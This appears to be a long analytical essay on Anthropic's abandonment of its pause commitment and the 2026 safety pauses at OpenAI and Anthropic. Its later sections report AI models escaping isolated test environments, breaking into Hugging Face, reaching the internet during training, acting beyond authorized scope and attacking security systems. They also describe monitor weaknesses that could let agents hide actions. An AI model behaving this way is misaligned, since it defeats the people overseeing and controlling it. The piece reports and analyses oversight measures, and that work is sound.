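Under v2.2, Anthropic expected to need ASL-4 safeguards for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such a model within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then. Anthropic would have had to pause, potentially for years, or prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

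To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic quoted RAND (2024), whose report on protecting model weights describes SL5 as "currently not possible". The quotation is accurate but is weaker evidence than it seems, because Williams and Freund equate Anthropic's ASL-4 security with SL4, which RAND did not call impossible. A system at SL4 should stop most of the standard operations that the world's most capable states can run more than a hundred times a year, while one at SL5 should stop most of the operations to which those states give top priority.

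SL4 would still be a heavy burden for a company that wants to move fast. RAND's benchmark requires isolated storage for the weights, hardware that limits how quickly data can leave, and four independent layers of security. The company would also have to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though a few might have started on SL4. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best ones.

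The outlook for SL5 has improved since Anthropic's announcement. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology. These facilities would run only finished models on fixed software, with limited outside connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company could not train its next model in one and probably could not run a mass-market chatbot from one.

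So a weaker version of the claim holds up. Anthropic probably could not have reached ASL-4 security in two years while developing and selling models at its usual pace. It might have done so by slowing down or serving far fewer customers, as Karnofsky accepts. Whether that would have been worthwhile depends on what else would have happened if Anthropic had slowed down.

Some of the delay may also have been avoidable. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that security of this kind would probably take years of planning, and RAND advised companies to start early on the slowest measures if they would need several security levels within a few years. Karnofsky doesn't estimate how much an earlier start would have helped.

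The case for dropping the promise is stronger when it concerns safeguards against models that pursue harmful goals of their own. Karnofsky points out that some of the main dangers may appear only in very advanced systems, which makes them hard to study beforehand. Much of the research is exploratory, and a company can't know whether or when it will succeed, though it can strengthen security by hiring more engineers.

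Karnofsky also thinks that an impossible target produces less work than a hard one. While Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3, staff knew roughly what they had to build. With ASL-4, they could either gamble on long shots or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometer run, which he would finish faster if he were trying to beat his own record rather than the world record. That is a good argument for setting nearer goals, but Anthropic could have set them without dropping the distant one. Karnofsky answers that teams need to know which plan to follow, and two incompatible plans would have confused them.

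### Whether a lone pause would only help rivals

Mowshowitz quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Kaplan said that if others continued, Anthropic would probably lose its relevance as a developer that understood the most advanced systems. Williams and Freund call this a real collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every leading developer does, so one company can take on all the disadvantages of stopping and still leave the world little safer.

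Karnofsky gives a bleaker account of the competition, in which some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore does not think AI in 2026 is a prisoner's dilemma, where all the companies would be better off if they slowed down together but each has a reason to keep going. If he is right, promises that depend on what competitors do will achieve little, since at least one competitor will never meet the condition and only a binding rule would stop it.

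One reader objected that a company's caution can change. If a careful company moves as fast as a careless one to keep up, it is no longer clear why anyone should call it careful. Anthropic can answer that it still builds better safeguards and does more safety research than rivals moving at the same speed. That may be true, but the argument for staying in the lead then depends on Anthropic continuing to behave better than its rivals after giving up a promise to do so. Mowshowitz expects it will, but only because he thinks its staff will choose to.

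Another reader compared the promise to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after an attack helps nobody, but a believable threat to retaliate may prevent the attack. Similarly, a pause might be pointless once companies are racing, but a believable promise to pause might have kept the race from becoming so intense. The reader was not sure this would have worked. It would have required rivals who wanted a slower race, and Karnofsky doubts that enough of them did.

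How much a pause would help rivals also depends on its length. A company would probably keep most of its lead if it stopped for three weeks to finish a classifier, but not if it stopped for three years. In their written cases, neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky estimates how much of its lead a company would lose in a pause of a given length, or how much more dangerous the new leader would be. The claim is convincing for the long pauses that ASL-4 might have required, but much less so for short ones.

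The argument about competition also doesn't explain why v3.0's promises to delay leave out weapons. If Anthropic had a clear lead and its safeguards against weapons misuse were late, it could wait without losing its lead, so the argument doesn't rule out a promise to do so.

Williams and Freund worry more about imitation. Many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and others may now weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without adopting its new Risk Reports and Roadmap. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this worry, because it took credit in its announcement for encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks.

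Karnofsky replies that a company which made such a promise only to look good would have abandoned it anyway once keeping it became burdensome. Writing before the pauses of summer 2026, he did not expect any leading developer to pause for long because of a policy like this. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' risk reports and so push those with weaker reports to match the good ones. The order of events gives him some support, since OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before v3.0 and cannot have been copying it. This shows that rivals could weaken their promises without Anthropic's example, but not that the example will have no effect.

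### Whether anyone would heed the alarm

A company that stops its most valuable work because of a danger gives up a great deal of money, which makes its warning more believable. Williams and Freund think a pause could have spurred action on the collective problem. They doubt that a report that found the risk unacceptably high but justified going ahead would have the same effect. They were less troubled by this loss than some, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

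Karnofsky thinks the signal would have failed in early 2026. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot yet persuade others that it is high. He expects Anthropic to stay in that zone for a long time. He argues that a pause there would make the company look deluded and would probably help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He adds that a call for everyone to stop is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so a company that has fallen behind may have less influence when it makes one.

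The inconclusive results on biological weapons show that the grey zone exists. But Karnofsky is guessing about how people would react to a pause, and so are Williams and Freund. Neither side cites a case in which a leading developer stopped work over such a danger and the public either heeded or ignored the warning.

The LessWrong commenter aysja argued that the same uncertainty is instead a reason for more caution, because no company can know it is acting safely if nobody can measure the danger well enough to agree on it. Even if Karnofsky is right that a pause might not persuade governments, continuing could still be unsafe, and a pause might be worth making for its direct effect on the risk even if nobody else noticed it.

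Other critics argued that companies can help create political will, not just observe it. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were "strong and broad political will" to treat AI like nuclear power. I.M.J. McInnis replied that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could help create that will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. McInnis said Amodei had instead opened many of his essays by dismissing the idea. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's leaders have rarely described the situation with proper urgency. He argues that a company can't fairly cite the lack of support for a slowdown unless it has been asking for one loudly.

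Anthropic's defenders pointed out that the company had supported regulation, funded political groups that favor it, and opposed a ban on state AI laws. A critic answered that most of the measures Anthropic supported would still let companies decide whether to proceed. Williams and Freund also found that the company's efforts fell short of what followed from its own argument, though they recognized that the political environment was difficult. If binding rules are the only solution, as Anthropic's argument implies, pressing for them should be close to the center of its safety work.

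Karnofsky and Habryka also disagree about what to learn from the failure of the 2023 plan. Habryka thinks people worried about AI put too much money and talent into tests and if-then promises, when they should have told policymakers directly that progress was already too fast. He cites SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and proposals to halt the construction of data centers. Karnofsky replies that he has seen almost no political support for slowing AI down immediately, and more for rules based on testing. His reply concerns how likely such a campaign was to succeed in those years, but doesn't address McInnis's request that the head of a leading AI company try.

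Karnofsky accepts that v3.0 could lead regulators to decide that the companies' talk of strong safeguards means little, because the companies don't plan to adopt them alone. Or regulators might decide that they can't leave safety to the companies. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true, and he would rather send an accurate message than maintain a promise that he did not expect any company to keep.

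### Whether the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment

If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the ASL-4 thresholds, it would have faced a long delay, which Karnofsky thinks would have had little public benefit. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result. Williams and Freund agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, which could mislead outsiders about the risk.

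This claim is plausible, and Karnofsky had no obvious reason to volunteer it, since it reflects badly on the process he worked in. Anthropic's close decisions about Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with it, but honest people with weak tests could have reached the same conclusions without pressure.

The larger dispute is about what to do when a company is tempted to understate a danger because admitting it would require a pause. aysja argued that the temptation should call into question the company's ability to govern itself. Anthropic responded to the temptation by dropping its promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that he had been describing psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. He does not regard that as a failure of governance.

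His answer is fair to the people involved but misses part of the objection. A finding of high risk could still worry customers, investors and regulators, so v3.0 reduces the pressure to understate risk but doesn't end it. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, as one would expect if staff now felt freer to report bad news, but under v3.0 even an honest finding of high risk could no longer delay a model.

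Anthropic could have kept the pause promise and let an outside reviewer decide when it applied. Karnofsky gives several reasons for moving slowly on outside review. Reviewers would see sensitive information, and the company would find it hard to rebut an unfair verdict without revealing secrets. Few suitable organizations are independent enough, partly because Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. He also thinks government agencies would be unwilling to criticize a particular company in public. These obstacles are real, but they are better reasons to delay handing over the decision than to leave it permanently with people who are under pressure not to pause.

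Chris Painter of METR had a different concern. He told *TIME* that without thresholds that could halt development, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A threshold works poorly as an alarm if a company is afraid to declare that it has been crossed, but outsiders can at least ask the company each time why it has not declared this.

### What else Anthropic could have done

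Williams and Freund see three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and invoked the competitor clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and added other measures. They dislike using the clause because it would reward the company for arguing that its own models added little risk. They prefer the open change, though their initial reaction was rather negative.

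Karnofsky also considered waiting until the last moment to change the policy, in case the safeguards succeeded. He decided against it because the old policy was distorting daily work, and because dropping a rule just as it begins to bind sends a worse message than changing it early. He expected that using the clause would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other developers that they could scrap promises that became inconvenient. Mowshowitz, who is much angrier about the change, agrees that announcing it in advance was better.

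Anthropic could have accepted all of these arguments without dropping the whole promise. Nobody knew how to meet parts of ASL-4, and the wait might have lasted years. ASL-3 had neither problem, since Anthropic had already built those protections at what it called a reasonable cost. It could have kept a promise to withdraw or delay any model that lost them. Williams and Freund also suggest minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval for releasing models above a certain level. These measures would have cost little and would not have depended on competitors.

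Anthropic was therefore probably right to drop an open-ended promise to wait for safeguards it did not know how to build, but it had much weaker reasons for dropping the parts of the promise it could keep.

### Whether the promise was misleading

Anthropic always had the right to revise its policy, but it could still have misled people if its staff told them to rely on the promise. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. He says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers.

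Habryka says he answered at the time that no company could achieve such security without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, employees told him he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to the company's head of security. He thinks their confidence did harm outside Anthropic. People who wanted America to beat China in AI assumed the developers could keep the weights out of Chinese hands, because Anthropic had committed to it.

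This is one person's account, and most of it comes from private conversations. The best public evidence is Evan Hubinger's defense of the 2023 policy, in which he told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear. Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only been explaining where the policy's lines were, and had never claimed that Anthropic would not move them. Habryka compared this to a website's operators assuring a worried user that they will never share private messages, then changing the privacy policy a week later and sharing them. The critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", which fits Habryka's reading better. By April 2026, the prediction market that grew out of the exchange put the chance of a pause at about zero.

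Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, thinks Habryka chose a bad example but accepts much of the broader criticism. He wrote that the text of v1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than v3.0 did. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Such an admission from a current employee is stronger evidence than an outsider's memory.

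Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked what Anthropic had gained from the impression. He suggested the company had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider hard rules. Thomas agreed the RSP had played some role in recruitment but disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such promises worked so that governments could later write them into law. Thomas declined to comment on whether the promise had also helped to attract investors.

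Ó hÉigeartaigh also asked when the company had decided that the commitments were not firm. Thomas said there had been no single moment, but that staff had wide access to early discussions of something like v3.0 by January 2025. Those discussions don't show that the company had already decided, and according to Mowshowitz the board approved the new policy only shortly before its release. Still, for about a year many employees knew that the promise might be dropped, while outsiders could judge only by the published text.

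Karnofsky deserves less criticism here than the company does. Both Habryka and Thomas say he was consistent from the start about not expecting a company to pause alone. But he also writes that when he promoted these policies in 2023, he already believed that nobody could protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He thought it worth agreeing on the goal anyway and hoped to "figure something out" later. That is reasonable for an aspiration, but the document called itself a commitment, and its readers had no way of knowing that one of the idea's main promoters saw part of it as an aspiration.

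In his replies to critics, Karnofsky asked for specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. He accepted that the complaints were probably partly true but said he had seen few details. His request is fair, since people have described the false impression much more fully than the harm it did. There is good evidence that Anthropic let many people believe the promise was firmer than it was, but it does not show that the company planned to deceive them.

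The loss of trust affects the new policy too. Mowshowitz now treats everything in it as a statement of intent, and Habryka objected when Thomas described one of its provisions as something Anthropic was "committed" to. Williams and Freund think the company can rebuild trust by doing what it says. Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit his pessimism was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period and the pause really hurts the company.

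### When a revisable promise can force research

A promise that a company can revise is still worth something if revising it would harm the company. The company may lose staff, customers' trust or its reputation with regulators, and it will weigh that loss against what it would lose by keeping the promise. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this comparison.

Suppose each month of pausing costs a developer 10 and revising the policy costs 50. The developer can also spend 20 on research that shortens the mitigation lag. It chooses whatever is cheapest.

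| Situation | Pause without research | Research, then a shorter pause | Revise the policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cuts the lag from 8 months to 2 | 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 50 | Research |
| Research cuts the lag from 36 months to 24 | 360 | 20 + 240 = 260 | 50 | Revise |
| Research cuts the lag from 8 months to 2, and revising costs only 30 | 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 30 | Revise |

The promise is weakest when safeguards are furthest from ready. With the shorter lag, it works even though the developer is free to break it. With the longer lag, the same developer makes the same promise but neither pauses nor does the research, although the research would have saved twice as many months. If revising costs 50, the developer will do the research only when less than three months of pausing would remain afterward.

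Lowering the cost of a pause does not necessarily help. A pause has to cost enough that the developer would do research to shorten it, but not so much that the developer would rather break its promise. If all its rivals stopped too, a month's pause might cost the developer only 1. It would then keep its promise in the first situation, but it would wait out the 8 months because the research would cost more than it saved. At 16 a month, research and a short pause would cost 52, so the developer would revise its promise instead.

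Anthropic's history roughly fits the first two rows. It built the ASL-3 classifiers when they were feasible, and it revised its policy when ASL-4 safeguards were not. But if Karnofsky is right that the public goal mattered more than the threat of a pause, the model overstates the threat's effect, and the Roadmap might lead to similar work without it.

The model leaves out several other things. A developer doesn't know how long the lag will last or whether the research will succeed. The research may be worth doing for other reasons, such as reassuring customers. The developer can lower a safeguard slightly instead of dropping it, and each revision may make the next one more or less damaging. The model also counts only the developer's losses, so it can't show whether the choice is good for anyone else. A developer could avoid all three options by finding that its AI model had not crossed the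 threshold. If the credibility lost through a doubtful finding counted as only 15, the developer would choose to make one in every row of the table, which is the distortion Karnofsky describes.

Karnofsky and his critics disagree partly about how heavily a company should be penalized for revising a promise. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, with no strong presumption against loosening a promise. Mowshowitz replies that public anger was the only thing enforcing the pause promise. Heavy penalties can keep a company from dropping a bad policy, but light ones let it drop a good policy when keeping it becomes difficult. Ideally, only revisions made for bad reasons would be penalized heavily, but outsiders often can't check the reasons a company gives. SB 53 does little to deter revisions, since it requires little more than a published explanation.

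### The Clean Air Act of 1970

US limits on car pollution are a real example of a deadline that slipped but still produced the technology. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later. The carmakers said they could not meet the deadlines. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave them an extra year for the 1975 standards, and further postponements followed. In 1977 Congress moved the deadlines into the early 1980s and relaxed the final standard for nitrogen oxides.

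Yet most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. When the agency granted the first delay, it also set interim standards that were tighter than the old ones, with the strictest in California, so the carmakers got more time but still had to make cleaner cars. The law failed to meet its original dates, but what the companies built achieved much of the law's purpose. A missed deadline or a changed requirement is therefore not enough to show that a promise was useless.

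The comparison fails in several ways. The law applied to every company that sold cars in the United States, so a manufacturer that paid for converters did not lose the market to one that ignored the rule. Engineers already understood the converter's basic chemistry and could measure its success in grams per mile, but there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model has dangerous goals. An extra year of dirty exhaust did serious but limited harm, while a single failure of the safeguards on a sufficiently dangerous model might be irreversible. Carmakers also had to persuade the agency, the courts or Congress to give them more time, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board's approval. Under the 1970 law, the agency could give carmakers an extra year only if they had made a good-faith effort to meet the standard.

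## Pauses and stricter safeguards, July to December 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its pause promise, leading developers began halting work because their safeguards were not good enough. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and other developers also disclosed that their models had taken unauthorized actions on outside systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

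### What OpenAI stopped

Most of OpenAI's pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. During RL, models now practice on long tasks with working tools, so they can do damage before their safety training is complete.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model built for long-running tasks. OpenAI suspended access after the model failed in ways that the company's usual tests had not caught. It restored limited access after writing new tests, improving the model's alignment and starting to monitor whole sequences of actions.

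The Hugging Face incident led to much larger stoppages, which OpenAI described on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided project by project what could resume. The table includes the later stoppages.

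| When | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What had to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face incident | Research runs that could execute code or might reach the internet | Varied by project | Isolation and network controls |
| After the July incident | Hugging Face incident | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
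| August 7 | Possible Critical cybersecurity capability in a new model, Astra | Astra work that fell short of new controls | Varied; much of it still paused on August 18 | Stricter isolation, limited tools and network access, monitoring |
| On hold by August 18 | The incident and the finding about Astra | The largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | Higher safety and security standards for the training environment |
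| September 20 | A research model reached the internet during training | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Extra barriers and repairs to newly found weaknesses |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | A public release planned for October | No end reported | Not reported |

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The August 7 stoppage is the clearest case in which a written threshold led a developer to pause. A model has Critical capability in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in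 Astra. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during a Critical model's development "irrespective of deployment plans", so keeping Astra in-house would not have exempted the company. OpenAI had also promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards.

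OpenAI acted earlier than the framework required. It stopped some work on Astra while it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, more than three weeks before it decided that the model had. Astra work that met the new controls continued. OpenAI also restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra on August 28, four days before it formally classed Astra as Critical.

Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard. OpenAI had described its new controls by August 7 and let only work that met them continue, so it can reasonably claim to have complied. But it was writing the controls while deciding which work could continue. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, had pointed out that the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be in those safeguards.

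OpenAI gave its reasons for the Critical classification on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI rated High. Astra also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

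Developers rarely get such clear evidence about biology. Testers can safely check whether a browser attack works, but nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a beginner make a real biological weapon. The "grey zone" that Karnofsky described lasted less than four weeks for Astra.

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release on the same day. The mitigation lag was 25 days, counting from August 7. That figure understates the work involved, because OpenAI had been strengthening its defenses against cyber misuse since February.

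Some of OpenAI's evidence was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and later investigation of users to deal with the rest. It also built a test, based on the July incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of runs. If it made no attempts in 100 runs, for example, its true rate could still plausibly be 3 percent.

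OpenAI released Astra in early September but initially limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give more people doing defensive work access to these functions through the Daybreak Blue program. It warned other customers that the monitors might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The September pause

On September 20, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model got out. The research model, which was still in training, exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 that cites OpenAI's report, the monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

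In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If this alert fell under that rule, staff were about two hours late. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to an OpenAI passage quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The improved monitoring had worked, but the isolation and the shutdown procedure had failed.

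OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. During the pause it added barriers at two independent layers and had teams of agents running on its best cybersecurity models attack the research environment. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of the results. The agents found no route to the internet they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, which are meant to isolate a program from the computer it runs on.

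Some of this work helped other companies. The agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and the project released fixed versions after OpenAI reported it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI resumed training without live internet access and intends to keep that access blocked until it considers its safeguards adequate. Its models practice on a stored copy of parts of the web instead. After the July incident, OpenAI had kept connections to a few services for purposes such as logging. Its agents later found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, which suggests that leaving even limited access open was a mistake.

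OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. The review found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account that its safeguards were ready.

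While training was stopped, OpenAI also abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the first Astra for doing so. OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also mentions the decision to hold the model back.

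A model does not cross a capability threshold by exceeding its instructions. But OpenAI counts alignment among the safeguards for a model with Critical cybersecurity capability, so such a failure could mean the safeguards are inadequate. The decision is consistent with the framework, though it is unclear whether the framework caused it. OpenAI did not hold back its other products. Its *Safety* page lists a safety report for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26 and the launch of GPT-6 Cyber on November 5.

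### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. The safety case resembles the affirmative case that Anthropic dropped in February, but OpenAI requires it while a model is still in training. For frontier training and evaluation, it must include evidence from large-scale attacks by OpenAI's own agents on the job's environment.

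In November, the company introduced a system for stopping such jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers every job on the company's research computers that runs a model. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing output. After someone orders a stop, the model can continue producing output for at most 35 seconds. This delay exists because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests.

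The researcher's program may keep running, but it receives no further output. OpenAI no longer has to rely on each program to shut itself down, an approach that failed in September. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model that monitors training can also order a stop. If Control Room fails, frontier research models produce no output until it works again.

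This is stronger than the 2023 promises in one respect. Those policies relied on executives to decide to stop, whereas a research job now needs continuing permission to run. But OpenAI sets the standard that a safety case must meet. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the company has published no independent test of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped a job.

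In a November 18 statement, OpenAI placed these measures in a wider scheme, which it presented as a response to the July incident. It did not announce a new pause. A model must now undergo a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. Internal use is riskier in some ways, since employees may give the model access to the internet, their Slack messages and the company's source code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment before internal use begins and monitors all the model's work during internal use.

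The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers, but the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitored activity made up 30 percent of the total, monitoring would add 6 percent to that total. OpenAI also wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

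The pauses therefore produced a good deal of safety work, most of it engineering. OpenAI knew how to isolate computers and extend its monitoring, which helps explain why the pauses lasted only weeks. It also changed its model training to do more to discourage cheating and dishonesty. But it admitted that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and it resumed without waiting for a solution to that research problem.

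### The framework OpenAI has yet to replace

On August 18, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Its safety page listed none between October 7 and November 9, and the November 18 statement describes current practice without replacing the framework. This evidence is fairly weak because OpenAI could have published a revision elsewhere.

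The April 2025 framework therefore seems to remain in force, including its competitor clause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause or mention a rival's safeguards in its August 7, August 18 and September 1 announcements about Astra. Astra became Critical before OpenAI made its expected update to the framework, so it is still unclear whether the clause could end a halt in development.

OpenAI's practice is now stricter than its framework in several ways. The framework does not call for training without internet access or for a safety case for each agentic research job. If the revised framework omits these rules, OpenAI could later drop them without amending it. California's SB 53 might not cover them either.

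### Anthropic's delays without a pause promise

Anthropic also stopped some work, although its February policy had removed the general promise to do so. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the settings in which models practice tasks.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced a longer delay, saying that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

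UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes Anthropic's work during the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun replacing outside software with its own. It was also training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make their weights harder to steal.

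Anthropic's policy did not require this delay. The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can do serious safety work without a binding promise to stop. But Anthropic chose the standard, timing and length of the delay, and could have chosen not to delay.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase almost half of a three-month lead. The actual loss should be less, since Anthropic continued smaller research projects. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

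Anthropic adopted another limit at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt.

techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either measure. The company decides when its safeguards are ready and which research counts as safety work. It had also released new models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay did not interrupt its current sales. The blogger nevertheless believes that Anthropic postponed something. The company had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October 26 filing for the stock market listing, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

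Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term. But he thinks even its best practices are badly inadequate, and that by racing to build superintelligence it encourages others to race too.

### Threshold, incidents or outside pressure

The written threshold best explains OpenAI's treatment of Astra. OpenAI tied the August 7 stoppage and its strictest security controls to the possibility that the model was Critical. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so the incident alone does not explain why OpenAI restricted it more than GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 also required OpenAI to follow its published framework, which gave the company a legal reason to take the classification seriously.

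But the Critical threshold doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped work after the July incident itself. The main model involved was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reached only the High threshold. OpenAI acknowledged that before the incident it had not monitored every training run that used tools. Its safety framework was more than two years old by then, but it closed this gap only after its models had broken into another company.

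OpenAI might have acted earlier under a stricter reading of the framework. The July incident was the kind of harm that the misalignment safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex are meant to prevent, but it happened during a test, and the framework's requirement applied to large-scale internal use.

The incidents also explain the September pause, which began on the day of the second escape. Their effect on the held RL run is harder to isolate, because OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Amodei said that an incident did not cause Anthropic's November delay, but the company's models had taken unauthorized actions earlier in the year, and it may have raised its standards partly as a result.

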